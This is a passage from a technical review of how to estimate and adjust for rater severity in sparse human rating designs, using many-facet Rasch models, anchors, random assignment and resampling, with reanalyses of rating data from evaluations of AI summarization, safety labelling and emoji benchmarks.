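For larger networks, Bailey and Cameron treat every rating as a 1-ohm resistor. The variance of the difference between two raters is then σ² times the electrical resistance between them. Two raters who share one item are connected by two resistors in series, which gives 2 ohms. If they share m items, the m parallel paths have a resistance of 2/m ohms. The variance therefore increases with longer chains between raters and decreases with additional routes.

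Suppose four raters, A, B, C and D, can make 30 ratings beyond one per item. In a chain, A and B both rate ten items, B and C another ten, and C and D another ten. The variance of the estimated difference in severity between A and D is then 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. If all four instead rate the same ten anchor items, which also takes 30 extra ratings (three per anchor), A and D share ten items directly and the variance is 0.2.

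| Overlap, with σ = 1 | Standard error, A and B | Standard error, A and C | Standard error, A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with ten items per neighbouring pair | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Ten anchor items scored by all four raters | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Five items for each of the six possible pairs | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A chain's disadvantage grows with its length. With 20 raters and 190 extra ratings, the standard error between the raters at the two ends of the chain is 1.95, while with ten anchors it is still 0.45.

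The last row of the table shows that spreading overlap evenly over all pairs of raters works as well as anchors in this model, and it gives more items a second rating. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes an algorithm that does this by listing every pair of raters and assigning items to each pair in turn. Anchors are easier to organise with hundreds of raters. In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) compared ways of connecting raters when most examinees have only one rating. They found the smallest standard errors when all the raters scored one common set, though giving every examinee two raters was more precise still.

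A large network can also have a bottleneck. If only one item connects two pools of 100 raters, and one person from each pool scored it, the standard error of the difference between any two raters from different pools is at least 1.41σ, however many ratings each pool contains. A bottleneck gives the Laplacian a small but nonzero eigenvalue.

Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, examined estimates of how much each elementary school teacher in North Carolina raises test scores. Students who have had more than one teacher provide the links between teachers, and they found these connections very weak. The usual large-sample formulas gave standard errors about 40% too small on average. The estimates also exaggerated how much teachers differ, because part of the spread was estimation error. For the same reason, weakly connected raters will seem to differ more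 in severity than they do.

*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) reanalyses a university grant competition in which eleven assessors scored 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal, and the ten proposals with the highest averages won funding. MacKay and colleagues fitted the additive model to a disguised version of the scores and estimated that assessors ranged from 20.7 points too harsh to 14.6 too generous. Adjusting for these differences would have replaced four of the ten winners. But the adjusted scores still had a typical uncertainty of about 8 points, so only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. A statistical comparison could not establish whether the adjusted scores were better than the simple averages.

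### When an adjustment does harm

An error in a rater's estimated severity affects every score the rater gave. Suppose A has scored 500 responses from one system and D has scored 500 from another, and no other rater has seen any of them. After adjustment, the random errors in these scores contribute 0.06 points to the standard error of the difference between the systems. The error in the estimated severities contributes 0.77 points with the chain and 0.45 with the anchors, and labelling more such responses would not reduce it.

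For two single responses, one scored by A and one by D, the same error matters much less. The standard error of the difference would be 1.41 if the severities were known, and is 1.61 with the chain and 1.48 with the anchors. This is consistent with a simulation study by Wind and Jones (summarised by Linacre in *Missing and sparse data considerations*), which found that reducing the overlap affected rater estimates more than examinee estimates.

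Adjustment can even make scores worse. If severities have variance σ²_r, the squared difference between two randomly chosen raters averages 2σ²_r. Leaving the scores alone keeps that error, while a full correction replaces it with an error of 2σ²/m. The correction therefore helps on average only if

m > σ²/σ²_r.

With the variance components from the earlier explanation of generalizability theory (0.70 for the residual and 0.30 for raters), two raters need at least three shared items for adjusting for severity to make comparisons between them more accurate. For the raters at the ends of a four-rater chain, each neighbouring pair needs more than seven. If training has reduced the variance of raters' severities to 0.01, two raters need more than 70 shared items. In *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, Yeates and McCray (2024) found that adjustment often made students'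 scores less accurate in simulated medical examinations where a few videos connected separate groups of examiners and the groups were equally strict on average.

### The risks of relying on a few anchors

With few anchors, one mistake can affect thousands of labels. A rater who misreads one of three anchors and scores it 3 points too low will appear 1 point too severe, and the correction will add 1 point to every score that rater gave. With 30 anchors, the same mistake would add only 0.1 points to each score.

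The choice of anchors matters as well as their number. If they all come from system A, and one rater scores A half a point lower because they dislike its style, the model will treat that difference as severity and add half a point to the rater's scores for *every* system. Anchors should therefore cover the systems, topics and kinds of harm in the rest of the data. Raters should not be able to recognise the anchors, because people may be more careful when they know someone is checking. Similarly, an adjustment based on videos assumes that examiners are as strict with a recording as with a student in the room.

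The two-category Rasch model compares raters only through their disagreements, so very easy anchors provide almost no information. Two raters of severity 0 disagree half the time about an item of quality 0, but only 3.5% of the time about an item of quality 4. If they both rate ten anchors of quality 4, there is a 70% chance that they will agree on all of them. Ten blatantly harmful outputs would therefore technically connect a safety team's raters but show little about who is stricter on borderline cases.

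The same problem can affect a whole dataset. Linacre analysed Olympic skating scores for ten years before noticing that all nine judges had given the top five performances 58 or 59 out of 60, and none of the other 75 more than 58. Every judge had scored every performance, but the Rasch model had no finite estimate of the gap between the groups because no judge ranked any of the lower 75 above any of the top five. The only symptom was that the program needed more than 700 rounds of calculation instead of the usual 20 or so.

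### Random assignment in place of overlap

Raters with no shared items are still comparable if chance decided who received which item. Suppose that each rater scores n items drawn at random from a pool with average quality μ and variance σ²_i. On average, rater r's mean score is

μ − ρ_r,

and its variance is (σ²_i + σ²)/n. Since μ is the same for everyone, the difference between two raters' means estimates the difference in their severities, with a variance of 2(σ²_i + σ²)/n.

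The variance of the estimated severity difference is larger with random items than with shared ones, though often only modestly, because one rater may happen to receive better items than the other. With an item variance of 0.50 and a residual variance of 0.70, 17 random items per rater are about as informative as 10 shared ones. If each rater has 200 random items, the standard error of the severity difference is 0.11, compared with 0.37 from 10 shared items alone. Shuffling the queue is therefore one of the easiest ways to make severities comparable.

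Research on courts depends on this method because two judges rarely decide the same case independently. *Leniency Designs* (2025) explains that courts and agencies often assign cases at random to ensure fairness, or nearly at random because staff rotate through shifts. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) measured each judge's severity by how often the judge released defendants without bail, compared with other judges in the same region handling the same type of crime. The severity estimate used for each defendant left out that defendant, because the decision being analysed would otherwise influence the estimate, especially when the judge had few cases.

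Assignment that looks random may not be. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) checked whether the kinds of cases in Philadelphia were balanced across judges. They were clearly unbalanced when the study grouped cases by courtroom and month, week, day or hour. Grouping by courtroom, day and legal representation improved the balance but covered less than a third of the cases. A labelling team can run a similar check on features known before scoring, such as the system, the language and the length of the prompt, but the check can't rule out imbalance in features it leaves out.

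The method fails when raters choose their items. Rater r's mean score then averages

μ + s_r − ρ_r,

where s_r is how much better that rater's items are than the pool. Suppose that two red-teamers write their own attacks and label the resulting harm. One writes attacks with an average true harm of 5 but labels them 2 points too low because of a high flagging threshold. The other's attacks have an average true harm of 3, and that person's threshold is normal. Both have an average label of 3, so they look equally strict and equally skilled. More attacks would not reveal the difference, but having each of them label some of the other's attacks would. Raters who skip upsetting or difficult items cause a milder version of the same problem.

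### Assuming a common distribution of severities

Another option is to assume that all the severities come from one distribution, usually a normal one, as Bayesian versions of the MFRM do. Statisticians call the resulting pull towards the average partial pooling. If a rater's unpooled estimate has error variance v, the pooled estimate is the unpooled one multiplied by

σ²_r / (σ²_r + v).

Suppose the rater variance is 0.30, the residual variance is 0.70, and a rater seems 1 point too severe on items whose quality is already well known. After two such items, v is 0.35 and the pooled estimate of the rater's severity is 0.46 points. After 20, v is 0.035 and the estimate is 0.90 points. If the assumed variance is right, pooling avoids the harm that a full correction can do when raters share few items.

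With separate groups of raters, partial pooling also assumes that the groups are equally severe on average, apart from chance differences in who joined each one. This is plausible if a company divided one pool of recruits at random, but doubtful if one group consists of doctors and the other of crowdworkers.

The results can depend heavily on the distributions the analyst assumes. In this example, two unconnected groups each have 5 raters and 50 responses. Every response has two ratings, and the raters share the work equally. The first group's scores average 0.6 points higher than the second's. The table uses the same variance components as before.

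| Assumption | Difference in average quality | Difference in average severity |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets of responses are equally good on average | 0 | 0.6 |
| The two groups of raters are equally severe on average | 0.6 | 0 |
| All responses come from one distribution and all raters from another | 0.08 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the model attributes the remaining 0.05 points to random error. It attributes most of the difference to severity because the average severity of 5 raters varies more by chance than the average quality of 50 responses. This is reasonable if each group received a random set of responses. If the first group received responses from a newer system, the model would remove most of a real improvement.

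Partial pooling always produces an answer, so it can hide that the data are disconnected. In *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression*, He and Robin (2026) prove that ridge regression, a closely related method that penalises large effects, also always produces an answer. They studied wages, with workers in place of items and employers in place of raters. The ridge estimates are biased, but in simulations of sparse networks they recovered the distribution of the effects much better than ordinary least squares did.

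In French wage data, He and Robin found that ordinary least squares suggested high-wage workers tended to work for low-wage firms, but ridge estimates reversed this. The least-squares result arose because overestimating a firm's effect leads to underestimating the effects of its workers. In ratings, overestimating a rater's severity instead leads to overestimating the quality of the items they rated. An analyst studying how items reach raters may therefore conclude from weakly connected data that harsh raters received better responses when they did not.

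### Severities carried over from earlier rounds

If the same people labelled an earlier batch, an analyst can hold their severities at the earlier estimates when adjusting the new scores. The raters then need no items in common in the new batch, but their standards must not have changed. A rater who has since become 0.3 points harsher will make the new responses they score look 0.3 points worse.

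A safer approach is to use the earlier estimate as a starting point and allow for change, as Uto does when modelling severity drift. Suppose a rater's earlier severity was 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2, and severities typically change by 0.3 between rounds. The starting estimate for the new round is still 0.6, but its standard error is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. With a residual variance of 0.70, this starting estimate is as informative as about five new scores for items of known quality.

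If all the raters become stricter together, neither approach can distinguish this from worse responses. Mixing some responses from the earlier batch into the new one solves this problem, provided the raters don't remember their previous scores.

### Steps for an analysis

An analyst with a sparse set of labels can proceed as follows.

1. Check connectivity after all filtering. Count how many items each pair of raters shares, and look for single raters or items that hold the network together. If labelling is still under way, collect the missing links now. Winsteps suggests moving some judges between panels, and recommends testing the plan on made-up ratings before anyone starts work.

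2. Choose the constraints before looking at which system wins. If the network is disconnected, decide from the way the project assigned its work whether equal average quality or equal average severity is more plausible. When raters chose their own items, neither may be. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* then suggests having experts compare work from the different groups and line up pieces of equal quality.

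3. Fit the model. Unusually slow convergence, or severities several logits from everyone else's, may mean that some of the links contain no useful disagreement.

4. Calculate the standard error of each comparison that matters, such as the difference between two systems, including the error in the severities. The standard errors for single raters are not enough. Winsteps notes that disconnected data have no effect on the standard errors that Facets reports, so these can look normal even when a comparison between groups is impossible.

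5. Vary the assumptions. Winsteps advises trying both constraints when the network is disconnected. With anchors, leave out one at a time, and with severities from an earlier round, allow for more drift. If system A beats system B only when the two groups of raters are equally severe, the result depends on that assumption more than on the labels.

6. Report the unadjusted scores beside the adjusted ones. They involve an assumption too, because comparing raw scores treats every rater as equally severe. When the two sets of scores disagree, readers need to know how much overlap the adjustment rests on. Yeates and McCray recommend keeping the original scores unless the groups of examiners differ greatly, and using smaller differences as a reason to train the examiners.

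## Simulation and resampling studies of sparse designs

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true rater severities and item qualities, generates ratings from them, leaves out most of the ratings to imitate a sparse design, and measures how far the severity estimates are from the true values. Resampling studies start from real ratings and repeatedly draw or delete some of them. This preserves the habits of real raters, but because the true values are unknown, these studies can only compare estimates from a thinner dataset with those from a fuller one.

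### Linking two rounds of ratings

In *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, Masaki Uto simulated two examinations with different examinees but some shared raters and tasks, such as essay questions. He fixed the severities of the shared raters and the difficulties of the shared tasks at their values from the first examination, then estimated everything else from the second. The second group of examinees was 0.5 logits less able on average. The estimation method assumed an average ability of zero unless the ratings indicated otherwise, so with too few shared raters and tasks it would underestimate this difference.

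Uto based his accuracy threshold on a case that needs no links, in which both examinations drew their examinees, raters and tasks from the same distributions. He calculated the typical error of the estimates in each of 30 repetitions and set the threshold at the mean of these errors plus two standard deviations. He judged a set of links sufficient if the average error with the less able examinees stayed below the threshold.

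| Examinees | Tasks | Raters | Missing ratings | Fewest links that met the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 3 (1 rater, 2 tasks) |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 60% | 4 (1 rater, 3 tasks) |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 6 (2 raters, 4 tasks) |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 10 (7 raters, 3 tasks) |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 90% | 12 (7 raters and 5 tasks, or 9 and 3) |

Linacre recommended at least five common raters and five common tasks, but Uto found no stated basis for this rule. It requires more links than necessary with 100 examinees and too few with 1,000. Five of each failed even with 80% of the ratings missing, although seven common raters and three common tasks, also ten links, narrowly passed.

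The totals in the table are therefore rough. With 100 examinees and 80% missing ratings, only one of the five ways to divide six links between raters and tasks passed, by 0.0006 logits. The thresholds also varied by chance, from 0.28 to 0.31 for the large examination with 80% missing ratings. The increase from six links to ten may not be due to the number of examinees alone, because the large examination also had twice as many raters and half as many tasks.

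Estimates can meet the threshold and still be imprecise. The threshold was about 0.14 logits with complete ratings and about 0.40 with 90% missing, so 12 links only ensure that linking adds little to an already large error. Conditions in the simulation were also more favourable than in a real project, because it used the common raters' true severities, whereas a real project would have only estimates from the earlier round.

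Uto tested two further complications with complete ratings. When the new raters were also 0.5 logits more severe on average, the minimum rose from three links to five. When about half of the common raters and tasks had changed since the first examination, typically by 0.10 logits for raters and 0.05 for tasks, linking required one or two more links.

What counts as an examinee in AI labelling depends on the purpose. When comparing systems, each system is an examinee and each prompt is a task. Such comparisons usually have a few systems and thousands of prompts, the reverse of Uto's design. When measuring the quality of individual responses, each response is an examinee and the criteria on the rating form are the tasks. The last row of the table then resembles a batch of 1,000 responses scored on five criteria by a team of 20, with two raters scoring each response on each criterion.

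If the form has not changed since the previous batch, the two batches share all five criteria. Uto's results then imply that about seven of the 20 raters should also have worked on the previous batch. More are probably needed, because the halo effect makes a rater's five scores for one response less informative than five independent scores.

### The number and choice of anchors

Uto's measure of error combines examinees, tasks and raters, but Wind and Jones (2018) examined them separately in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*. Their simulation imitated large, sparsely connected assessment systems, such as those in which observers evaluate teachers. They varied the size of the linking set, its position on the scale and how well it fitted the Rasch model. The estimates for examinees and tasks were robust to all three. The severity estimates were also fairly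 robust, but smaller linking sets degraded them more.

A simple calculation reproduces the difference between raters and examinees. Suppose that weak links add an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits to the estimates of both quality and severity. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits for quality and 0.5 for severity, the correlation between true and estimated values is 0.98 for quality but only 0.86 for severity.

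High correlations can therefore give readers too much confidence in the estimates. According to *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, Wind and Jones's estimates with three, six and eight linking performances per rater correlated at 0.99 or higher. But in the example with a correlation of 0.98, the difference between two systems, each scored by a single rater, would still have a standard error of at least 0.42 logits, because collecting more responses does not average out errors in the severity estimates.

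Correlating the adjustments is a harder test than correlating the adjusted scores. Peter Yeates and colleagues ran the harder test in the same paper with data from a real medical examination, in which eight groups of examiners assessed 113 students. The groups had no students in common, but 73 of the examiners also scored four videos of students, which linked the groups. Yeates and colleagues deleted some of the video scores, reran the many-facet Rasch analysis and compared each student's adjustment with the original one.

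| Videos per examiner | Median correlation with the adjustments from all four | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.91 |

These figures make the smaller sets look better than they are, because the full set contains the same videos. When Yeates and colleagues compared adjustments from two videos with adjustments from the other two, the median correlation was 0.58. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, this implies a reliability of about 0.73 for adjustments from all four videos. Even this estimate is optimistic, because every version of the analysis used the same live scores and so shared any errors in them.

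When only one video was used, the adjustments depended heavily on which one. Those based on video A alone had a correlation of 0.91 with the original adjustments, compared with 0.36 for video C alone. Adjustments also tended to be larger when fewer videos were used, so a labelling team that uses only one or two anchors may make larger corrections with less evidence.

Some examiners declined to score the videos, just as some labellers would skip extra work. Reducing participation from 76% to 60% changed little, with a median correlation of 0.95. At 50%, the median correlation fell to 0.78, and in one of the five versions it was only 0.29.

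An earlier study, *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, used a similar method with the Test of Spoken English. All the raters in a scoring session rated six benchmark tapes on top of their normal work. According to the summary by Yeates and colleagues, including linking performances changed the severity estimates substantially, but the quality of the links did not depend consistently on how many tapes the analysis used. If some tapes are much better links than others, a consistent pattern may be hard to find with at most six.

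Theory and simulation give different answers about how to pair raters when every item has two ratings. Suppose 20 raters form a ring, each sharing items only with their two neighbours. By the resistance calculation explained earlier, the severity difference between raters on opposite sides has about five times the variance it would have if each rater shared items equally with all 19 others. Yet DeMars and colleagues found slightly smaller standard errors when raters shared many examinees with two partners than when they shared one examinee with each of many partners. One possible explanation is that a single rater's standard error need not include the error in comparing that rater with a distant one.

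Once the raters have left, an analyst can't add anchors but can try group anchoring, which fixes each separate group's average by assumption. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested the method in a simulation and on 13 raters' scores for 75 musical performances by high-school students. Its estimates for students matched those from a fully connected design about as closely as estimates from partially connected designs did, especially in larger samples. The estimates for raters were less stable, and according to the paper, the method may be unsuitable for evaluating severity. Group anchoring might therefore help to rank responses from a finished project, but it is a poor basis for telling a labeller that they are too harsh.

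### Detecting severe and central raters

Finding the unusual raters in a pool is easier than estimating everyone's severity. In *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*, Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) simulated designs in which two raters score some of the work. They flagged raters with extreme severity estimates as severe, and used the spread of each rater's thresholds to find raters who overuse the middle of the scale. They rarely flagged a normal rater or missed an unusual one, and missing ratings made almost no difference.

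This is consistent with the results on anchors. Suppose normal raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits and a severe rater has a severity of 1.5 logits. An estimate with a standard error of 0.3 logits is then precise enough to identify the severe rater, but nearly useless for correcting the differences among the normal raters, because its error is as large as those differences.

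*The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects* (Wind and Jones, 2019) simulated lenient, severe and central raters under three designs. In the first, all raters scored common anchor performances. The second used planned overlaps between raters, and the third used a "spiral" that rotated the work among them. Unusual raters could be detected under all three designs, but how well each statistic worked depended on the design, the type of rater effect and the proportion of unusual raters.

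The proportion of severe raters matters partly because the model measures severity against the pool's average. If one rater in 20 is 1 logit too severe, that rater's estimate will be about 0.95 and the others will appear 0.05 logits lenient. If eight of the 20 are too severe by the same amount, their estimates will be only 0.6, and the 12 normal raters will appear 0.4 logits lenient. An analyst who flags everyone more than 0.75 logits from the average will find the single severe rater but none of the eight. A safety team whose members all learned the same overcautious reading of the guidelines could have this problem.

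Generalizability theory is less suited than the many-facet Rasch model to identifying problems with individual raters. *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) applied both methods to the same simulated sparse data. Earlier comparisons had used real, complete data, in which researchers could not control the rater effects. Both methods gave useful information about rating quality, but the Rasch analysis revealed centrality and bias more readily.

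Centrality is hard to see in variance components. Suppose the item variance is 0.50, the residual variance is 0.70, and one of ten raters spreads the items only half as widely as the others do, with the same random error. In a crossed design, this rater raises the residual variance by about 0.01, which is too small to notice and would not identify the rater. A Rasch model with separate thresholds for each rater has a parameter for this habit.

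### From simulated raters to crowdworkers

In Uto's study, the same Rasch model generated and analysed the ratings, so the results show how well the method works when its assumptions are correct. The simulated raters never misread an instruction, skipped an upsetting conversation or disliked one system's style. If real raters do these things, a design may need more links than were sufficient in the simulation, and the simulation cannot show how many more.

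Most of these studies also imitate examinations, which have more overlap between raters than crowd labelling does. In Uto's sparsest design, two of 20 raters scored each of 5,000 performances. Although 90% of the possible ratings were missing, each of the 190 possible pairs of raters shared about 26 performances. In the MultiPref preference dataset, two annotators would share only about 2.4 comparisons on average, even if the work were spread evenly.

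Examiners are also usually trained on a common scoring guide. Crowdworkers with little training may differ more in severity, which leaves more for a correction to remove. If they are also less consistent, each shared item provides less information about how large the correction should be. Studies of examinations cannot show which effect matters more for a particular labelling project.

### Resampling labels while keeping track of raters

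Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real safety labels instead of simulating raters. They asked how many labels a developer needs to tell a better model from a worse one. These models produce labels themselves, as a toxicity classifier does, and the developer measures how well those labels match people's.

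The researchers used three datasets. In DICES, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations for safety. In a toxicity dataset from Stanford, 17,280 raters labelled 107,620 social-media comments in batches of 20, with the same group labelling every comment in a batch. In D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries judged 4,554 items for offensiveness.

Each run went as follows.

1. Draw items and human labels at random, with replacement, to serve as the reference.
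2. Draw a second set of human labels for the same items. This is "model A", which imitates people as well as another group of people would.
3. Draw a third set and replace a fraction of it, such as 30%, with random labels. This is "model B", which is worse by construction.
4. Calculate how much better A matches the reference than B does.
5. Mix the labels of A and B at random and repeat the calculation, to find how large a gap arises by chance.

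After 1,000 runs, the p-value is the proportion of chance gaps that exceed the observed gap between A and B. Since A really is better, the p-value should approach zero as the number of labels grows.

The important choice is how to draw the raters. Drawing one set of raters and using their labels for all the items, or for a whole batch, preserves a harsh rater's effect on every item they label, whereas drawing new raters for each item treats every label as independent.

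Ignoring rater severity makes an evaluation look more precise than it is, because adding items does not average out the severities of a small panel.

Pandita and colleagues confirmed on real labels that a difference between models is harder to detect when the same raters cover all the items. In DICES, with 5,000 labels and 30% of model B's labels randomised, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 with separate draws and 0.045 with the same raters throughout. The effect was larger when the models were closer. With 20% of B's labels randomised, detecting the difference in F1 score (which combines precision and recall) took 5,000 labels with separate draws and 50,000 with the same raters. The difference in accuracy took 25,000 labels to detect with separate draws and was still not significant at 50,000 with the same raters.

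On the toxicity data, keeping the batches together raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 labels to 2,500 for four of the eight measures, including accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for three others. These figures are coarse because the researchers tried only nine budgets, among them 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. Where the measured budget rose from 500 to 2,500, the true increase could be anything from just over twofold to nearly tenfold.

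The tests on real datasets still had artificial elements. Model B's errors were random, whereas a real model tends to repeat the same mistakes. Pandita and colleagues also sampled up to 100 labels per item even when far fewer people had labelled it, which repeats the opinions of the same few people. Their three sampling schemes suit crossed data, separate batches and independent labels. They note that sparse, overlapping assignments, which many AI labelling projects use, may need a different scheme.

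### More items or more raters per item

A team with a fixed number of labels to collect can spread them over many items or have many raters label a few. The right balance depends on what the team wants to estimate and whether the same raters label every item.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 labels, the aim is to estimate the average score of a system's responses, and the variance components are 0.50 for items, 0.30 for raters and 0.70 for the residual. With one panel of K raters for all N items, the variance of the average is

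0.50/N + 0.30/K + 0.70/1,000.

If every item has its own raters, the severities average out over all 1,000 labels, and the variance is 0.50/N + 1.00/1,000.

| Raters per item | Items | Standard error, same panel for every item | Standard error, different raters for every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 333 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
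| 100 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

When one panel labels every item, the best number of raters is the square root of (budget × rater variance / item variance), which is about 24 here. When each item has different raters, one label per item is best. So advice to label more items is sound for a large, rotating workforce but can be badly wrong for a panel of three. When one panel scores two systems on the same prompts, rater severity cancels out of the comparison, and the variances of the system-by-rater and system-by-prompt interactions replace the rater and item variances in the formula.

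The balance also changes if the aim is to measure disagreement. Suppose 30% of people would call a comment toxic. The standard error of the observed share is about 20 percentage points with five raters and under 5 with 100. Measures that compare the spread of model and human answers therefore benefit from many raters per item, while accuracy uses only the most common answer.

The resampling results broadly follow this logic. On DICES, the average difference between the two spreads of answers worked best with 40 raters per item under separate draws and with 100 when raters stayed together. On the toxicity data, the best number rose from 9 to 20. Accuracy worked best with one label per comment on the toxicity data under both schemes, but with 40 on DICES, so the best number of raters does not depend on the measure alone. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled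 those for the toxicity data, which suggests that the size of the rater pool explains part of the difference between the datasets.

They recommend that builders of evaluation datasets collect more than the usual three to five labels per item. This is good advice for measuring disagreement and for any evaluation that relies on a small panel. It is less convincing for estimating an overall average with a large pool, where one label per item does better in the table.

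Collecting one label per item leaves no overlap between raters, so researchers can't estimate the raters' severities or correct the scores of single responses unless items were assigned to raters at random. Anchor items that every rater labels would restore the overlap, but with 100 raters, ten anchors would take 1,000 labels, the entire budget in the table.

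## Reanalysed ratings of response quality

A reanalysis of real ratings can compare how systems rank before and after adjusting for rater severity, and check whether the data can support the change.

### Summaries from 19 systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study of summarization. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, content coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems, including models trained on human feedback, models trained on example summaries and, as baselines, human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article. There were 6,312 ratings in all.

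The raters agreed only moderately. Weighted kappa, an agreement coefficient that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values understate the agreement because most raters gave many 7s, which makes agreement by chance likely. On accuracy, two raters gave a summary identical scores 68.5% of the time. Raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be severe, raters 2, 6 and 8 were lenient, and rater 10 also mostly used the middle of the scale.

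T5, a model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average rating of the trained systems. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a many-facet Rasch model (MFRM) with rater-specific thresholds, two systems trained on human feedback rose above both T5 and the human-written summaries. They concluded that raw averages had misrepresented the systems, because some had lenient raters and others had raters who were harsh or favoured the middle of the scale.

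That conclusion requires all the systems to be on one scale, and it is unclear how they were placed on one. Since the joint model could not be estimated, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system's summaries. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero point, so the ranking depends on how the analyst or the software sets all 19 zero points. They do not state a constraint that links the fits, and the usual choices have very different consequences.

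| Constraint in each system's fit | Meaning of the system's average quality |
|---|---|
| Average quality is zero | None, because every system averages zero |
| Average rater severity is zero | Quality relative to that system's own raters |
| One chosen rater has severity zero | Quality by that rater's standard for that system |
| Severities are fixed at values estimated from all the systems | Quality on a common scale |

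Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but A's raters are on average 0.8 logits harsher than the whole pool and B's are 0.2 logits more lenient. If each system's ratings are fitted separately, with its raters' average severity set to zero, A will still appear 1 logit worse than B because the adjustment doesn't remove the difference in average severity between the two groups of raters.

The separate fits also lose most of the links between raters. Each fit contains only one summary of each article, so raters are linked only by summaries that two or more of them scored. This removes one reason Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give for considering the data sufficiently connected, which is that raters scored several summaries of the same article. Two or more raters scored 371 summaries across all the systems, or about 20 per system. If each of these had two raters, at least 85 of the 105 possible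 pairs of raters shared no summary by a given system. Each fit also had to estimate six thresholds for every rater, from an average of only 22 summaries per rater.

Differences in severity may not explain the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by about the same amount. If one rater were a full point harsher than the rest, and that rater's share of the ratings were 5 percentage points higher for one system than for another, the difference between the two systems' raw averages would change by only 0.05 points.

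As an intermediate step, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a partial credit model, which converts the scores to logits but has no rater terms. One of the human-feedback systems overtook a competitor in that analysis too, so at least some of the reordering came from changing the scale rather than from correcting for rater severity.

A real difference of opinion could also have contributed. When severity is estimated separately for each system, a rater's dislike of one system counts as severity towards it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that the raters of the top-ranked system, especially rater 10, scored it severely. If rater 10 had a lower opinion of its summaries than other people did, the adjustment raised the system's score by discounting that opinion.

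The analysis gives good reason to look more closely at rater 10, who stands out in many of the fits, but it does not establish that the two models wrote better summaries than people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish themselves call the results a proof of concept. A simple check would be to compare systems only on summaries of the same article scored by the same rater. If a rater's severity is constant, it cancels out of those comparisons and does not need to be estimated.

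### A joint fit

Fitting one model to all the summaries avoids the 19 arbitrary zero points. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) does this with SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries in which 16 systems each summarised 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The model estimates a separate quality for each summary and has no term for the system, so an analyst could average the estimates for each system and compare the averages directly.

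Cong and colleagues also used the estimates to compare human raters with language models. They fitted the same kind of model to ratings by seven of the larger language models in their study. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.41 when the human estimates came from all eight raters, and 0.69 when they came from the experts alone.

Severity is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because the MFRM adjusted for it both times. When every rater scores every summary, the adjustment cannot change the order of the summaries, since summaries with equal totals get equal estimates. More likely, the crowdworkers were noisier than the experts or valued different things. The higher correlation shows how much can depend on differences between raters that a severity term does not adjust for. Even after the adjustment, the typical gap between a human rating and the model's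 prediction was 0.89 points on the five-point scale. The higher correlation does not prove that the experts were right, because experts and language models could share a bias.

### Eight systems, three raters

*Two Emojis of Difference* (September 2026) is two researchers' audit of their own benchmark. Eight language models used one to five emojis to summarize the emotion in a sentence. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's output for 290 Bangla sentences on a five-point scale, which gave 6,960 ratings with none missing.

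The raters differed greatly in severity, with averages of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Because the design was fully crossed, this had no effect on the comparison between systems. The raters' different preferences did. *Two Emojis of Difference* gives these mean squares:

| Source | Mean square |
|---|---|
| System | 11.85 |
| System by rater | 20.25 |
| Residual | 0.64 |

Dividing the system mean square by the residual mean square gives F = 18.62, which is highly significant. But if the conclusion should hold for other raters, the correct divisor is the system-by-rater mean square, which gives F = 0.59 (p = 0.76). Of the 28 differences between pairs of systems, 19 were significant in a paired test over sentences, but none were in a test that treated raters as the unit of replication. All three raters agreed on which system was better in only 5 of the 28 pairs.

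The top system also depended on who was on the panel. According to the paper's abstract, removing any one of the three raters changes the top system, but its detailed results show a change for only two of them. Gemma-3-27B ranked first both with the full panel and without the second rater. Claude-3-Haiku ranked first without the first rater and last without the third.

### Would 27 raters be enough?

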